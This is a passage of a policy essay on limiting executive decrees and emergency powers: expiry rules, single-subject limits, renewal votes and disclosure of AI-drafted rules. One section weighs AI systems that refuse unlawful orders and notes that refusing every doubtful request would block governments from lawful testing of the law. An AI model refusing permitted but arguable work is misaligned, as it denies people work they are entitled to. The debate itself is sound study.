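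The government can also add unrelated matters to a decree while parliament is enacting it. In 2006, parliament amended a decree on security at the Winter Olympics to punish cannabis offences as severely as heroin offences. The government had made the vote on the bill a confidence vote, which cut the debate short. The Constitutional Court struck down the drug provisions in 2014, after courts had sentenced many people under them (Corte costituzionale, 2014). The court's *Relazione annuale 2025* repeats the principle that amendments must concern the decree's own subject. This limits what one law can contain, but a loyal majority could still approve fifty separate decrees in an afternoon.

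A rule that decrees expire unless the legislature approves them works better than the alternatives against a large number of decrees when the legislature is hostile or divided, as in Brazil since 2023. It offers little protection at any volume if the majority is loyal to the executive. Requiring a separate recorded vote on each decree would at least slow approval, and members would have to answer for each vote at the next election.

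### Proposals for AI drafting

Some critics want agencies to disclose when they use AI, but people would soon learn nothing from a label alone, because almost every official document would carry one. Publishing the instructions that officials gave the model would be more useful, though agencies may resist this, as the housing department has. If agencies issued more rules, opponents would also have more prompts to search, though they could use their own models to help.

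Disclosure would work better alongside Ascher's limit, that an agency should issue no more AI-written text than its officials can review. Each rule could name the official who checked it and state how many hours the review took. If one lawyer was listed as having reviewed forty rules in a week, opponents would have a good reason to look for mistakes in all of them.

Rozenshtein suggests that national emergencies could end after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renewed them. He says the main obstacle is that a president can veto limits on his own power. A 30-day limit would have ended the emergency over Canada in early March 2025 unless both chambers had renewed it. The Senate passed a resolution against the emergency in April, so renewal might well have failed, although some senators may have felt free to vote that way because the House was blocking the resolution.

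Such a law would need the same two protections as other expiry rules, a ban on reissue and a requirement that Congress vote on each renewal separately. Without the ban, a president could declare the same emergency again on day 31, with a new justification from a language model. And if Congress could renew all 40 or more emergencies with one line in a spending bill, it probably would. Many of these emergencies support sanctions that few members oppose, so separate votes would take up time that Congress might prefer to spend on the controversial ones.

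The third idea is to build AI systems that refuse to help with unlawful orders. Unlike a court or a committee, such a system would keep up with growing volume, because it would check each text while drafting it. Rozenshtein objects that nobody yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means. Better models will help with clear cases, but the legality of many important orders is unclear until a court rules. Even the justices who ruled against the birthright citizenship order disagreed about why it was unlawful. A model would hardly restrain governments if it accepted every arguable request, but refusing every doubtful one would stop them from testing the law, which they are entitled to do.

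A narrower version is more promising. The model could refuse to redraft a measure that a court has blocked unless the new text addressed the court's reasons, and government systems could refuse to carry out an order that a judge had suspended. But the executive could switch to an open model without these limits. A law would have to require the limits, and outsiders would need a way to check that the executive was still using the restricted systems.

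### The cost in real emergencies

Every safeguard that slows a bad decree could also slow a good one. An expiry rule causes the least delay at the start, because the decree takes effect at once and the legislature votes on it later. Brazil's Congress let most of Lula's decrees lapse, but it still approved emergency money after the 2024 floods in Rio Grande do Sul.

The harm comes later, when a decree that people have relied on loses its legal force. Retroactive expiry is especially harsh because someone who obeyed the decree may find that it never legally existed. Colombia's Constitutional Court reduced this harm in the La Guajira case by letting measures against the water shortage continue for a year. Courts and legislatures can make such exceptions, but each one slightly increases a government's incentive to act first.

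Expiry also weakens presidents who have few allies in the legislature. Argentina's annual inflation was above 200 percent when Milei took office, and decree 70/2023 might have lapsed under a 90-day rule. His supporters can reasonably say that Congress would have blocked reforms the country needed. But the decree also dealt with rents and the ownership of football clubs, which Congress could have debated in the usual way. A rule limiting each decree to one subject would let a government act on urgent matters without including the rest in the same decree.

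Comment periods are the safeguard least suited to emergencies, because they delay a rule from taking effect. A regulator that finds a dangerous fault in an aircraft can't wait 30 days for comments, so some version of the good-cause exception has to stay. Congress could make rules issued under the exception expire, perhaps after six months, unless the agency has completed the ordinary procedure by then.

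Legislatures can usually find time to vote on a real emergency. Ukraine's parliament approved 30 days of martial law on the day Russia invaded in February 2022 and repeatedly renewed it during the war, usually for 90 days at a time.
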